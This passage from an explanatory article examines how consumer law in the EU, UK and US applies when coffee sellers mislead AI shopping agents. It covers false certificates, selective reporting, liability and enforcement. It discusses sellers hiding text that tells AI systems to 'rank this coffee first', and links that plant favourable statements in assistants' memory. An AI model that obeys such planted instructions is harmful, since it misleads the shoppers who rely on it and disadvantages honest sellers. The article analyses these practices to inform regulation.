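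The money at stake is growing. Maier and colleagues cite reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of its launch in January 2026. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who use Sparky spend roughly 35% more than those who don't, though this may be because keen shoppers are more likely to use it. Owens and Law, who work for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, want the law to require AI agents to act in the user's interest, as it requires of many human agents. Such a duty could stop a provider from favouring sponsors, but it wouldn't fund farm inspections.

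Users could pay for the checks. In the table above, checking a quarter of 1,000 firms costs $1.25 million, or $1.25 each for a million subscribers. But if the checks lead roasters to pay growers more, people who never subscribed can buy the same coffee, so many would let others pay.

A nonprofit could also run the filter. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* describes AskCR, an AI adviser that uses the organization's own product tests and is free from commercial influence. The organization is also working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on principles for loyal agents, including how they should disclose incentives and manage conflicts. Product tests can't show what a grower earned, so an ethical filter would also need investigators.

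If firms paid for the checks, they would have to pay into a common fund and have no say in who checked them. Otherwise, the filter could repeat the conflict of interest in Gujarat's pollution audits, where firms chose and paid their own auditors. A regulator backed the reform in Gujarat, but if a provider acted alone, roasters might prefer to sell through a less demanding agent.

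## What does the law say when a firm misleads an agent instead of a person?

Regulators and courts can fine a roaster that games a filter or make it compensate customers, which an agent provider can't do. But their rules mostly concern what sellers tell people, and an agent may be the only reader of a seller's claims. Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher point out in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that laws on false advertising, disclosure and trademarks assume that a person is thinking about the purchase.

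### Who has to be misled?

Under EU law, a claim is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every fact in it is correct. It must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), leaving out information that the average consumer needs can be misleading too. Courts assume this consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. British law uses a similar test.

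Suppose a roaster hides text in its product page telling AI systems to recommend its coffee as the fairest. The roaster wins if a court asks whether the average consumer would believe the text, because anyone who saw it would recognise the trick. But it may well lose if the court asks whether an average consumer who uses an agent would end up buying different coffee because of the text. No court appears to have decided which test applies.

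There are good arguments that misleading an agent can count as misleading the person it shops for. In most cases a person still makes the purchase, relying on what the agent has passed on. Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, notes that British payment rules require a person's active consent at the point of sale. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, stresses in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that the effect on consumers' decisions matters more than the technology used. But the CMA was discussing businesses whose own agents mislead customers, not sellers who deceive a customer's agent.

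If the agent buys without asking, a court must also decide whether the agent's choice counts as the consumer's. A US appeals court recently considered a similar question, about computer access rather than deception, in a dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

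Lawyers at Linklaters question in *Custobots and consumer law* whether the old tests would still be appropriate if buyers' agents dealt directly with sellers' agents. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from Europe's consumer organisations, calls for an updated definition of the average consumer. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objects that redefining the term would create vague standards and upset settled law.

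### The rules on ethical claims at the end of 2026

The EU bans some practices outright, without requiring proof that they would mislead an average consumer. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) added several such bans, which member states had to apply from September 27, 2026. Sellers may no longer call a product "eco-friendly" or "green" without proof of excellent environmental performance, or make an environmental claim about a whole product when the claim is true of only one part. They also may not display a sustainability label unless a public authority created it or an independent third party monitors compliance.

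Most of these bans cover only environmental claims. The ban on unmonitored labels also covers social claims, so a roaster can't put its own unmonitored "Grower Promise" seal on coffee it sells in the EU. But the sentence "we care about our growers" falls under the ordinary test for misleading claims, as do most statements about wages or animal welfare. A firm that wants to look ethical without changing its conduct therefore has more legal freedom to write about its workers than about its carbon emissions.

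A second EU law, the Green Claims Directive, would have required firms to have many environmental claims verified before using them. C2C Certified (2026), which runs a certification scheme, described the proposal in April as withdrawn. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would turn the existing rules on unfair practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add rules for AI agents, but it isn't law yet, and Parliament and the member states may change it.

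In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS thinks its definition of these practices is broad enough to cover how providers design their agents, but calls the law's application to them "uncertain and untested".

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice that deceives no one can still be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's Green Guides explain how it applies the Act to environmental claims, but they aren't binding and don't cover wages. The agency's "Made in USA" rule is binding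 but covers only a product's origin.

### A false certificate in the product data

Suppose the roaster copies another company's fair-pay certificate number into the data it sends to online shops. This is clearly unlawful in the EU, where an older ban, still in force, forbids sellers from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved their product. The UK has the same ban. In the United States, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive once a shop or an agent passed it on to a buyer.

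The roaster would have a weak defence if it argued that a data field isn't a claim to consumers because no consumer reads it. Sellers fill in such fields so that shops and agents will use them to sell the product.

The ban also applies to a seller that has an approval but doesn't comply with its terms. That could include the roaster that buys 6% of its beans from a certified cooperative and lists the certificate on the page for its breakfast blend. The certificate is genuine, but listing it there implies that the scheme approved the blend. If the scheme's rules don't allow that, the roaster is probably breaking the law, so the narrow certificate carries a legal risk as well as the risk of a scandal. The roaster would be safer if it filled in the whole record, including what the certificate covers, but then a careful agent would see that it covers only a small share of the beans.

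### A true but selective report

The roaster can lawfully move all its price figures from a PDF to a web page. It is arguable whether its product page can lawfully give only the $3.40 a pound that it pays for 6% of its beans. That figure is accurate but could still mislead, because many readers would assume that it applies to the whole bag. A court would have to decide what average consumers would infer and whether growers' pay would affect their decision to buy.

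The case would be simpler if the claim were environmental. If 6% of the roaster's beans were organic and its page implied that all of them were, the outright ban would apply. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a product described as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled.

The law is weakest when a coffee roaster publishes every figure but puts the average price it pays growers after long stories about the best-paid ones. A careful person would find the average, so the page may well be lawful, even if an agent gives that figure hardly any weight.

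The roaster could also put its best stories in a report for investors. EU rules on unfair practices cover only businesses' conduct toward consumers, as the European Outdoor Group, a trade body, notes in its summary of the Commission's guidance. Few shoppers read investor reports, but agents do, and they may repeat the contents to someone choosing coffee. Laws against misleading investors weren't designed to protect people buying coffee. If the roaster linked to the report from its product page, it would find it harder to argue that the report wasn't aimed at shoppers.

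### Text that only machines can see

Hidden text isn't unlawful in itself. Much of the product data that websites provide for search engines is invisible to visitors, and a roaster that accurately states its prices there is helping its customers. A false certificate in hidden text is as unlawful as one anywhere else in the product data.

The hard case is a hidden instruction that makes no factual claim, such as "rank this coffee first". Any honest trader would probably consider this improper, but in the EU an improper practice is generally unfair only if it is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour. So the outcome again depends on whether misleading the agent is enough.

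The proposed Digital Fairness Act wouldn't clearly settle this. Its Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, but William Fry points out that it doesn't mention sellers who manipulate an agent, for example through hidden instructions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would also ban interfaces that "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". A regulator could argue that hidden text distorts a consumer's behaviour by manipulating their agent. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who use agents.

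In the UK, CMS warns that firms might trick consumers' agents in ways the consumers can't see, but it doesn't say whether the law forbids this. In the United States, the FTC could try applying the unfairness rule, since shoppers can't reasonably avoid text they can't see. It would have to show substantial harm, although a small loss to many people can be enough.

The links Microsoft found, which planted favourable statements in assistants' memory, might be easier to challenge than hidden text on a product page. A person clicks such a link expecting only a summary, so the firm has deceived them directly.

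### Seller, marketplace or agent provider?

The seller is the obvious party to hold liable for its own claims. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a marketplace that merely hosts those claims generally isn't liable for unlawful content until it knows about it. But it can lose this protection in consumer cases if it presents the information in a way that makes the average consumer think it comes from the marketplace itself. A marketplace's assistant might do that by restating a seller's claim in its own words. According to the Columbia researchers, Amazon and Walmart have the technical ability to notice contradictory origin claims. A marketplace that had noticed them would also find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

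An agent provider could be liable even if a seller fooled it. In a 2013 case, a travel agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels, which had promised this and then broken their word. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the advertisement could be misleading even if the agency had taken proper care. A provider is in a similar position if its agent relies on a false record and tells users that a coffee is certified.

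EU law may also require a provider to explain its ethical filter. Since September, a trader that compares products and tells consumers about the products' environmental or social characteristics has had to explain its method, which products and suppliers it compared, and how it keeps the information up to date. A shopping agent that ranks coffees by growers' pay seems to fit this. It is unclear how much detail the explanation needs, so the provider may still be able to keep secret the exact weight it gives each factor.

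British guidance is similar. The CMA tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. For example, a deal-comparison service should disclose how much of the market its agent searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with suppliers. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance isn't legally binding. The guidance is also written mainly for businesses that use agents to serve their own customers. Downes thinks it is less clear who is responsible when ChatGPT or Gemini sends someone to a fraudulent retailer or misrepresents a product.

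In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects platforms from liability for what others post. It is less clear whether the law covers text that a platform's own AI writes.

The Digital Fairness Act would deal more directly with providers that profit from a lenient filter. A provider that received payment for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest with the seller, would have to tell the user and get their approval for that purchase, even if the user had allowed the agent to buy without asking. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, notes that it is unclear whether the rule covers a commission that the seller pays only after the sale. If it doesn't, the roaster that offers an extra 5% commission could escape it.

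The proposal would also let a business that is liable for an unfair online practice recover money from partners who contributed to it. A provider might use this against the company that supplied its language model, or perhaps against a seller that gave it false data.

### Enforcement

No regulator appears to have punished a firm for misleading a shopping agent. The new EU bans had applied for only about two months by the end of November. The CMA has acted against websites that use false urgency to pressure shoppers. Those cases involved human shoppers, but they show that the CMA is willing to examine how a system influences choices as well as what a seller claims.

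The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and under the Digital Fairness Act the Commission could impose up to 6%. The Commission could fine only practices that harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states, covering two thirds of the EU's population, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). A small roaster's practices would rarely affect that many consumers.

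In smaller cross-border cases, national authorities would impose the fines, and each country would have to set its maximum fine at 4% or more of the firm's turnover in the affected countries. A roaster that sells 100,000 bags at $10 each has a turnover of $1 million, so a 4% fine would cost it $40,000. In the earlier example, gaming the filter earned the roaster $50,000 a year more than paying its growers fairly. A country that chose the lowest permitted maximum couldn't deter the roaster through fines alone, even if it caught it every year.

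Competitors may have more reason to act than regulators. Jones Day notes that the proposal would keep the existing right of consumers, organisations and competitors to sue over unfair practices. An honest roaster that lost sales to a rival's hidden text could save a copy of the page as evidence. It would be harder to show that the text changed what agents recommended, because the agent provider holds the records of those recommendations. The proposal would let courts order disclosure of evidence about how an online practice works, with some protection for trade secrets.
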